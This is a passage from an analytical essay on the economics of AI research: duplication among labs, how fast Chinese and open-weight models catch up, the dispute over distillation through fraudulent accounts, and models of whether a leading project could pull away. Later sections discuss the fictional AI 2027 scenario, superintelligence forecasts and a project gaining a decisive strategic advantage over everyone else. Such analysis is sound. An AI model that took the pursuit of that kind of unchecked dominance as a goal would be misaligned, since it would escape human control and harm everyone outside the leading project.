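The exponent also shows why companies may do too much of this research. If the pace of discovery is proportional to R^λ, where R is research input, one more unit of input adds only λ times as many discoveries as the average unit yields. At a λ of 0.6, a company that adds a researcher may make the average number of discoveries per researcher, but the field gains only 60% of that number, because others would have made the rest. In 2000, Jones and John Williams weighed this loss against the benefits of research that companies fail to capture, and concluded that a market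 economy typically does too little research, except when duplication is strong and interest rates are high.

Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on the size of λ, but economists have often estimated it for research in general. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the published estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of why studies get different results. The average estimate was around 0.2, which implies far more crowding than takeoff modellers usually assume.

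| λ | Source of the value | Gain in pace from doubling research input | Repeats among the discoveries of five isolated labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 15% | 72% |
| 0.3 | Low end of Davidson and Houlden's range | 23% | 68% |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden's central value | 52% | 47% |
| 0.7 | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | No crowding | 100% | 0% |

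The last column is an upper limit for five equal labs, because it is calculated as if all crowding came from researchers across the field finding the same things.

A λ of 0.2 would also weaken the initial effect of automating research. With 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, the equation would give a speed-up of about 8 instead of 15. Neither figure accounts for the easy gains already made.

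However, modellers have good reasons not to use 0.2 for AI labs. The estimate changes with the method. Sequeira and Neves found that it tends to be higher when studies measure research by labour, and lower when they measure it by population or include only rich countries. It is also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for badly measured inputs. Random errors in measuring research effort make its effect look weaker than it is, so some of the apparent crowding may come from poor data. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to publish some results than others.

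Even a perfect estimate for whole economies would describe a different situation from competition among a few AI labs. When a country doubles its research, the additional scientists spread out over medicine, engineering and many other fields, where they seldom duplicate each other's work. AI labs train similar systems for the same customers and compare them on the same tests, so their research might overlap more. But each lab can coordinate its own staff in a way that a country cannot. It is unclear from the national figures which of these differences has the larger effect, and the figures don't cover research by AI systems.

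### Patent races

Economists have also studied duplication by modelling companies that race to make a discovery and win a single prize, usually a patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company pays at the start for a chance of making the discovery in any given month. Loury showed that companies together invest more than would be best for society, because each one counts its own chance of winning but ignores that its win may only take the prize from a rival that was about to succeed.

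Racing does not necessarily waste effort. Suppose that a lab working alone would need ten months on average to make a discovery, with the same chance of success every month. Five such labs would make the first discovery after two months on average, using ten lab-months of work, the same as the single lab. If the winner publishes and the others stop, no work is wasted. If the winner keeps the discovery secret and the others carry on until they succeed, each of the remaining four needs another ten months on average, so secrecy adds 40 lab-months of duplicated work and raises the total to 50.

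Real labs' chances of success are neither independent nor constant, since the labs start from the same literature and may all be waiting for the same missing idea. Still, the example helps explain why duplicating the VP ≠ VNP proofs may have taken less extra work than duplicating the reasoning models. Rivals have little reason to continue once a proof is published, but a published AI model gives them a strong reason to build their own unless the developer also shares the method and the trained model.

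Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research and still make too little progress, because each company pays for its own version of the same improvement. Their model describes AI labs better than a race for one patent does. Few patents stop a lab from using an idea it found itself, and the second or third company to offer a reasoning model can still earn billions from it. Labs therefore have reason to duplicate a discovery even after a rival has made it, which the simplest patent-race models rule out.

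The theory is less clear about how much research each lab would do if it had more rivals. In Loury's model, a company invests less as the number of competitors grows, because its chance of winning falls. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reversed this result in 1980 by letting companies pay as they go and stop when someone wins, so that each works harder when it has more rivals. AI labs are closer to Lee and Wilde's model because they can move chips between projects within days, but they also sign long contracts for those chips in advance.

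### Experiments cost more than final training runs

The amount of compute that labs waste through duplication depends on what they use their chips for. Dylan Patel estimates, as described earlier, that about 50% of a lab's compute goes to research and 10% to developing the final model. Epoch AI similarly estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models.

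Patel's proportions allow a rough estimate of how much compute five equal labs use on duplicated work. If the labs merged and trained one final model of the same size instead of five, they would free four-fifths of the 10% used for final training runs, or 8% of their total compute. Moving all of it to research would increase research compute by 16% and, at a λ of 0.6, speed up research by about 9%. If 47% of research repeated what rivals had found, as in the table above, the repeated work would use 23.5% of the labs' total compute, about three times as much as the redundant final runs.

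That second figure is probably too high, because labs would have to repeat some experiments even if they shared everything. An AI lab that reads about a better training method has to check that it works with its own data, chips and model design, and that it still works at a larger scale. This testing takes some resources, though fewer than the search that found the method. A merged project with a single design could skip many of these tests.

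It is also unclear how much labs overlap in the research that uses most of the compute. The well-known examples of duplicated research are large advances such as reasoning models, which every lab could see were important. Software progress also depends on many small improvements to data, training and chip use, and outsiders rarely learn which of these improvements more than one lab has found. Measuring the overlap directly would require experiment records from at least two competing labs.

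### What parallel attempts achieve

Repeating a search can be worthwhile when any one attempt is likely to fail, but it wastes the most effort when the problem is easy enough for every lab to solve. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. They produce 0.5 successes on average, and only 18% of those are repeats. If each attempt has an 80% chance, five attempts are almost certain to produce at least one success, but 75% of the successes are repeats.

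All of this depends on the attempts being independent. If five labs had such similar methods that they always solved the same 10% of problems, four of every five solutions would be repeats. Some evidence suggests that their models have similar abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after Astra solved the problems, other models did well on them too, even without hints. Much of what the other models lacked was the knowledge of which problems were within reach.

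The history of VP ≠ VNP shows why a single plan can be risky. In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed using algebraic geometry and representation theory on such problems, and researchers pursued this programme for more than twenty years. 新智元 recounts that others eventually showed its original route could not give the required bound. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. An organisation that had committed all its researchers to the geometric programme would have missed the approach that worked.

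A second attempt can also confirm a result. Confirmation adds little to a proof that a computer has already checked, but it is valuable in AI research, where a new training method may appear to work because of luck in one experiment or a quirk of one lab's data. If another lab finds the same improvement with a different model, the method is more likely to be generally useful. The rest of the field benefits only if both labs disclose their results. If they keep them secret, the work is still duplicated, but neither lab can use the other's result to check its own.

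A single developer can also get these benefits. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that one developer should often pursue several designs at once while testing is cheap, then choose among them before the expensive stage begins. A pooled AI project could do the same with small experiments before its final training run, and it could tell its teams which approaches had failed. The argument for separate labs is that managers of one project may share mistaken beliefs and drop an unfashionable approach too early, while a rival has something to gain by proving them wrong. This argument is weaker when the labs think alike, so companies that hire from each other and chase the same benchmarks provide less protection against shared mistakes than the same number of more independent labs would.

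### Copied researchers

Automation could reduce duplication inside a lab, because automated researchers can share all their experiment records. When Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it gave them a tool that kept a plain-language description of each intermediate theorem, so that agents could find and reuse each other's results. They finished in just under two weeks, but they were following a known proof, which made the work easier to divide than in research where nobody knows which steps will be needed.

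Copies of the same system also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks today's AI copies are less diverse than a human team of the same size, but that developers should eventually be able to make them more diverse, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. A lab that wanted less duplication could train some of its AI researchers to favour unusual approaches.

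Neither remedy works across companies. In July 2026, two groups using the same AI model in different ways proved the same result in quantum cryptography, as the journalist Peter Hall reported. They learned of each other by chance. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, a doctoral student who had received a draft of one proof heard about the other in a meeting the same afternoon and put the groups in touch. They have since discussed combining their papers. Competing labs that keep their work secret would have no such meeting, and each would have thousands of AI researchers trained on much the same literature. Automation might then make each lab better organised while increasing the share of its discoveries that its rivals also make.

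If so, field-wide crowding would describe research better than crowding within each lab, and merging labs or sharing results would help more than it does now. Trammell proposes an experiment that could test part of this. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. That would show how λ behaves inside one organisation. To measure duplication between rivals, they could split the same number of agents into groups that cannot see each other's work, give each group a different lab's model, and count the improvements found by more than one group.

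## DeepSeek, distillation and how fast rivals catch up

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly equalled the full version of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The diffusion lag, or time to catch up, was 130 days counting from o1-preview, but only about five weeks counting from the full version, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. Five weeks is too short to copy a finished model, so DeepSeek must already have been working on the approach.

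The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a more independent comparison using a later version of R1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2, close to o1's 142.7, which makes the lag a little over five months. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored about 147.

R1 needed little compute by the standards of the time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, the model R1 is built on, and 4.0 × 10^24 in total for the May version of R1. Three months earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about the same score with roughly eight times as much compute. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, so a rival starting from nothing would have needed to spend far more.

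Rivals could build on DeepSeek's method because the company published it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3, using the simple rewards already described. The resulting model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this by first training V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. After another round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model generate many answers and included the best in a set of about 800,000 training examples. After training on this set, it used more reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

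DeepSeek also made R1 an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, but kept the training data private. Other labs thus received an idea, a tested recipe and a working model on the same day. R1 matched o1 on tests but was not as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many real coding tasks.

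### How far behind the followers are

Since R1, estimates of the lag have ranged from a couple of weeks to ten months. Much of the spread comes from how researchers define "catching up". For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark results.

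The average lag under this rule was four months. It rises to six if the open model's score must be strictly higher. A third method, applied to the same data, divides the average gap of 8 points by the 14 points a year that the best score has gained since late 2024, which gives a lag of about seven months.

The choice of tests matters as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body known as CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students taking an exam, using the equation

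chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. It fitted these values to results from mathematics, science, programming, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and gave the five subjects equal weight. V4 Pro came out about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had chosen, it was only about two months behind.

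V4 Pro solved 96 or 97% of the problems on three mathematics tests, nearly as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of converting software between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a similar pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

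Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated computer networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

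| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models with the best models | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | 8 months |
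| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models with closed models, visual reasoning | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap with the U.S. at a couple of weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He thought Moonshot was further behind in the first stage of training than in the later stages. He also noted that the lag was shorter in months than before, but that more progress now happened each month.

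Most 2026 estimates of the Chinese lag fall between four and eight months. They show no clear trend, since the gap in hacking narrowed while the gap on Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

### What each route carries

Progress can reach a rival by several routes, and some carry much more than others.

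| Route | What the rival gains | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An idea, often with a recipe and a list of dead ends | The trained model, the data and the chips |
| Open weights | A complete trained model | The data and experience needed to train its successor |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including unpublished ideas and failures | The former employer's models, data and chips |
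| Products that can be studied | Proof that something is possible | The method |
| Distillation | Particular skills, in the form of good answers | Skills it did not ask about, and the research behind them |
| Theft | Potentially anything, including unreleased models | The chips to run and improve what it stole |

Open weights spread the most progress to the most people, and a developer cannot take them back. They also let leaders learn from followers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. A calculation that assumes only the Chinese companies learn would therefore miss part of the spillover.

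Staff who move to a rival can take ideas that no product reveals, such as which large experiments failed. Whether this counts as theft is sometimes a legal question. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stealing an unreleased model could give a rival even more. The Cipher Brief argues that if the model was built to automate AI research, a thief could use it to develop the next generation, or distil its abilities into smaller models that need fewer chips.

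### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is paying for one expensive answer and reusing it many times.

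On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models and had used one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K3. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

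In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is twenty times the 800,000 examples in R1's training set, although nobody outside the three companies knows how many of the exchanges they used for training. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely.

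The evidence about R1 itself is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that the agencies say DeepSeek used for R1 and V3. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1 was released in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. The older OpenAI models on the list could have contributed to the original. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately distilling those models.

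China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In these replies, neither ministry addressed the allegation that companies had used false accounts to get around access rules.

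A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's figures are consistent with both views. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that training becomes twice as efficient every six months, which leaves a factor of nearly six to explain. Distillation could account for it, but so could unusually efficient engineering or tuning to public benchmarks. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is also speculative. Only the developers could test the effect of distillation directly, by training the same model with and without the distilled examples.

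### Why matching answers is not enough to lead

In its simplest form, distillation adjusts the student model to make the teacher's answers more probable. For each question, training reduces

−log P(teacher's answer | question)

where P is the probability that the student assigns to that answer. The student reaches the best possible average result when it answers exactly as the teacher does. Nothing in the calculation rewards it for solving a problem that the teacher cannot solve.

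The student also learns mainly from the questions its developer thought to ask, which can leave it strong in some areas and weak in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models at hacking, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that American developers block many requests for help with attacks, so there are fewer good answers to copy.

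A developer can surpass the model it distilled by adding its own reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of their source. It then needs its own experiments, chips and researchers, as the leader did. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

This limit may become less important as AI systems do more of the research. If a follower copies a model's skill at designing experiments, it gains better AI researchers as well as better answers. In the standard equation, its research labour rises immediately. But its chips limit how many of those researchers it can run, and it also needs compute for their experiments. A copied research model would help a follower advance the frontier, though usually more slowly than a leader with several times the compute.

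### What would slow diffusion

American developers can make their products harder to copy by hiding the models' detailed reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. The US agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, though this could harm legitimate customers who send many similar requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that better detection will make the abilities of distilled models hard to sustain. That is most plausible for companies that need a steady supply of new answers, since blocking an account does not remove what a model has already learned.

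If a company keeps a model for internal use, rivals cannot query it to distil it, and they may not know what it can do. Researchers who change jobs could still pass on the ideas behind it, and spies could steal it, so security becomes more important when a company stops releasing its best systems. The company also gives up revenue that it could spend on more chips.

Internal models make the published lags misleading, because Epoch AI and the government institutes mostly compare released models. The relation is

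true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

where holding time is how long a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. Suppose that the measured lag is seven months, the leader holds its models for three months and the follower for one. The true lag is then nine months. If the leader stopped releasing new models altogether, its rivals would steadily catch up with its last public one. The measured lag would shrink even if the true lag were growing.

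Limits on followers' compute would also slow diffusion, because a company with few chips may know exactly how a rival trained a model and still be unable to repeat it. Distillation reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month lag to both chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation, so the lag alone could not be used to separate their effects.

### From a lag to a spillover

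A diffusion lag does not translate directly into the spillover, σ. Suppose that a follower working alone would progress at a fraction p of the leader's pace, but its lag stays constant while progress is steady. It must be advancing as fast as the leader, so the missing progress comes from outside. If all of it comes from the leader and none repeats the follower's own discoveries,

σ = 1 − p

The length of the lag does not appear. A constant lag of two months and a constant lag of twelve imply the same spillover.

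Dylan Patel's estimate of 200 megawatts for a large Chinese lab is about a seventh of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If power is a rough guide to research compute, p is (1/7)^0.6, or 0.31, at the central value of λ, and the spillover would be 0.69. The spillover falls to 0.32 if λ is 0.2 and rises to 0.86 if λ is 1, so the result depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

The lag may also reflect a shortage of chips more than of ideas. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab with a seventh of the training compute would be about ten months behind even if it received every software improvement immediately. That is longer than most of the lags measured in 2026. A seven-month lag is therefore not evidence that American companies keep their discoveries secret for seven months.

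Comparisons between American and Chinese models are even weaker evidence about σ among the American leaders. Two labs with equal resources and equally good research would stay level whether they shared everything or nothing, so a zero gap between their models is compatible with any value of σ.

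## AI 2027: does the leading company pull away?

The lags measured so far come from a period when people still did most AI research. Once AI does most of it, whether a lead grows or shrinks will depend on how much each advance speeds up the next and how much leaks to rivals. The best-known scenario in which the leader pulls away is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind and hardly affect the plot. Its serious competitor is a Chinese company, DeepCent, which keeps up largely because Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

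### What the authors calculated and what they imagined

The scenario's takeoff dates draw on a calculation about one company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the leading company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimates how long that company then needs to reach superintelligence. For each step on the way, the paper estimates how many years human researchers would take with a fixed supply of chips, then divides by the "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up software research.

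| Step | Humans alone | Progress multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in all fields | 95 years | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the second step the multiplier averages about 64, which reduces 19 years to 0.3 years. These are medians, and the 80% range for the second step runs from two weeks to 56 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the scenario fits ten years of AI progress into 13 months, and that their own model gives about a 20% chance of something faster. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the model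 described earlier, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later.

This calculation leaves out rivals' chips, discoveries and spies. Dean's compute forecast covers several companies, but it projects how many chips they will have, not how good their software will be. AI 2027 bases the rest on judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants played companies and governments. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise begins in April 2027, when China already has the stolen model. It therefore can't show whether China would have kept up without the theft.

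In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, in line with most real estimates for Chinese companies that year. In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and decides to keep it for internal use. The next month Chinese spies copy it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with 10% of the world's AI compute to OpenBrain's 20%.

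The other American companies together have about 50%, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. Yet in July their new models only approach what OpenBrain had in January, and they don't affect the pace of progress in the story. They matter mainly as a reserve for OpenBrain, since the US government draws up a plan to seize their data centres and hand them over to it if China threatens to catch up.

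### When a head start grows

The standard equation gives a way to check whether a lead like OpenBrain's would last. With AI doing all the research on a fixed supply of chips, the equation simplifies to

dS/dt = k · S^(1+m), where m = λα − β

The growth rate of software is k · S^m, where k is proportional to s^λ for a developer with compute share s. The exponent m is 0.05 at Davidson and Houlden's central values, and it is positive exactly when r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

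Suppose two developers have equal compute and share nothing, but one has better software. If r is above 1, the leader's software grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio of their software levels keeps rising until software nears its ceiling. If r is exactly 1, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If r is below 1, the follower grows faster and the two converge.

Unequal compute changes the last result. With r below 1, the ratio between the developers' software no longer falls to 1 but settles at

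(s₁/s₂)^(λ/(β − λα))

whatever head start either of them had. If β is 0.4, the exponent is 6, so a developer with twice the compute ends up with software 64 times as good. This takes a long time. If the two start level and the better-equipped one initially doubles its software every 11 days, it is about 14 times ahead after a year.

The next table compares four values of r, with λ kept at 0.6, α kept at 0.5, and the leader's software eight times as good as the follower's.

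| r | Leader's growth rate relative to the follower's, with equal compute | Compute the follower needs to grow as fast as the leader | Long-run software ratio if the leader has twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.2 times the leader's | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 times | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | The same | No limit |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 times | 64 |

("No limit" ignores the ceiling on software.)

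At the central r of 1.2, progress accelerates, but compute still matters far more than a head start in software. A follower whose software is eight times worse needs only 19% more compute than the leader to grow as fast, and with any more than that it eventually overtakes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive an r of 4 from their own forecast. They argue that Davidson's estimates miss too much of the benefit of new algorithms, because they mostly measure how much less compute is needed to match old results. New algorithms also make possible things that older ones could never do with any amount of compute. If they are right, the follower needs more than twice the leader's chips, and being first is a large advantage. The AI Futures Project's later model gives the opposite result more often than not.

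### A constant lag and a changing gap

Two equal developers on the same path stay the same number of months apart, whatever r is, but faster growth puts more progress between them. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lag is half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. At ten times that pace, the same lag is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

The central run of Davidson and Houlden's model shows how the gap would develop if a follower with equal compute and no access to the leader's discoveries reached every stage three months after the leader, including automating its research.

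| Time since the leader automated its research | Leader's software relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| Just before | 2 times as good |
| 3 months, when the follower automates | About 400 times |
| A little over 4 months | About 500 times |
| 1 year | About 9 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |

Most of this gap opens because the leader automates first. If the leader's software had kept doubling every 11 days without accelerating, it would still have been about 240 times as good as the follower's after three months. The value of r, the focus of much of the debate, accounts for the difference between 240 and 400.

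The gap closes again because software becomes harder to improve near its ceiling. The leader slows down first, while the follower keeps making gains the leader has already made. Once both are close to the ceiling, they differ only in their chips. The leader would therefore have limited time to turn better software into lasting power. In this run, its software is more than 250 times as good as the follower's for a little under four months.

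The same reasoning explains why DeepCent is still only two months behind OpenBrain in the scenario's October 2027, even though in August its AI speeds up its research tenfold and OpenBrain's AI speeds up its own 25-fold. OpenBrain's multiplier was also 10 in June, so DeepCent is passing through the stage that OpenBrain passed through two months earlier. The lag grows only because DeepCent has fewer chips. With half of OpenBrain's compute and λ at 0.6, it moves through each stage at 0.66 times OpenBrain's speed, and the lag grows by about ten days a month. On its own, DeepCent would be 2.7 months behind by October, which is not far from the two months in the scenario.

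DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain gets shorter in calendar time, but the gap in algorithmic progress grows. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind. AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast at that point, so the lag equals nine months of work at the human pace. The theft of Agent-2 reduces the lag to two months by August 2027, but OpenBrain does nearly three years of human-pace work in those two months, so the gap in progress more than triples.

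### Local or worldwide takeoff

The debate over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world began long before anyone modeled the question mathematically. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held the main exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated again in person in June 2011.

Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be local. An AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, without waiting for anybody else. A single project might go from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". Projects could do little to help one another, because AI systems with different designs would have trouble using each other's learned skills.

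Hanson expected AI takeoff to be closer to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention becoming a starting point for others. Growth could become much faster than today's, but the whole world would speed up together. In "Dreams of Autarky", a post included in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson warned that people tend to imagine future groups as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. A team that cut itself off would lose the gains from trading with everyone else.

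Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was therefore about the spillover, σ, and only partly about speed. An r well above 1 gives Yudkowsky's result if σ is close to zero and the leader is far enough ahead. With the same r and a σ close to 1, the whole industry accelerates, as Hanson expected.

Events since then have partly supported both men. Distillation moves skills between models with different designs, which Yudkowsky thought would be difficult, and five companies had reasoning models within six months of the first. But Hanson thought AI would need a huge stock of knowledge and admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts by hand. Today's models do have that knowledge, but they acquired it from text with general learning methods, and a few companies train all the best ones. Neither man's view quite fits an industry where a handful of companies do most of the development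 and quickly copy one another.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A local takeoff could give one project what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). That project could dominate everyone else, though it might choose not to. Bostrom argued that if takeoff lasted only days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would have time to go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or years, either outcome would be possible.

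In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario, argued that even a slow takeoff could produce such an advantage. By "slow" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead in technology could probably have conquered the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

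A company would also have to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo thought this plausible because he expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. Britain failed to keep its industrial secrets, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard only itself for a few years.

He later found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time in this step, as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the delay remains three seconds. The same is true of two companies that keep all their discoveries secret. If the leading company instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as though most of the acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both cars.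 The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the delay shrinks.

If everyone's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company with secret improvements worth half an order of magnitude is six months ahead. If public discoveries make everyone progress ten times faster, the same improvements put it 18 days ahead. The review concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

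Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He guessed that one company could still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for that figure, which would depend on how much of the remaining 70% the company could use and its rivals could not. OpenBrain is an extreme case because it makes most of its later advances with its own AI researchers and publishes little about them, so its rivals gain little from them.

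### Would the ideas spread fast enough?

How far the leading company pulls ahead depends on how diffusion responds to faster research. If a secret always takes three months to reach a rival, the delay in the central run stays at three months and the software gap reaches 500-fold. If a rival instead immediately receives some fraction σ of the progress it would otherwise have missed, the gap widens only 1 − σ times as fast. A σ of 0.5 would halve the leader's gain of eight or nine doublings, so the final ratio would be closer to 20 or 30 than to 500.

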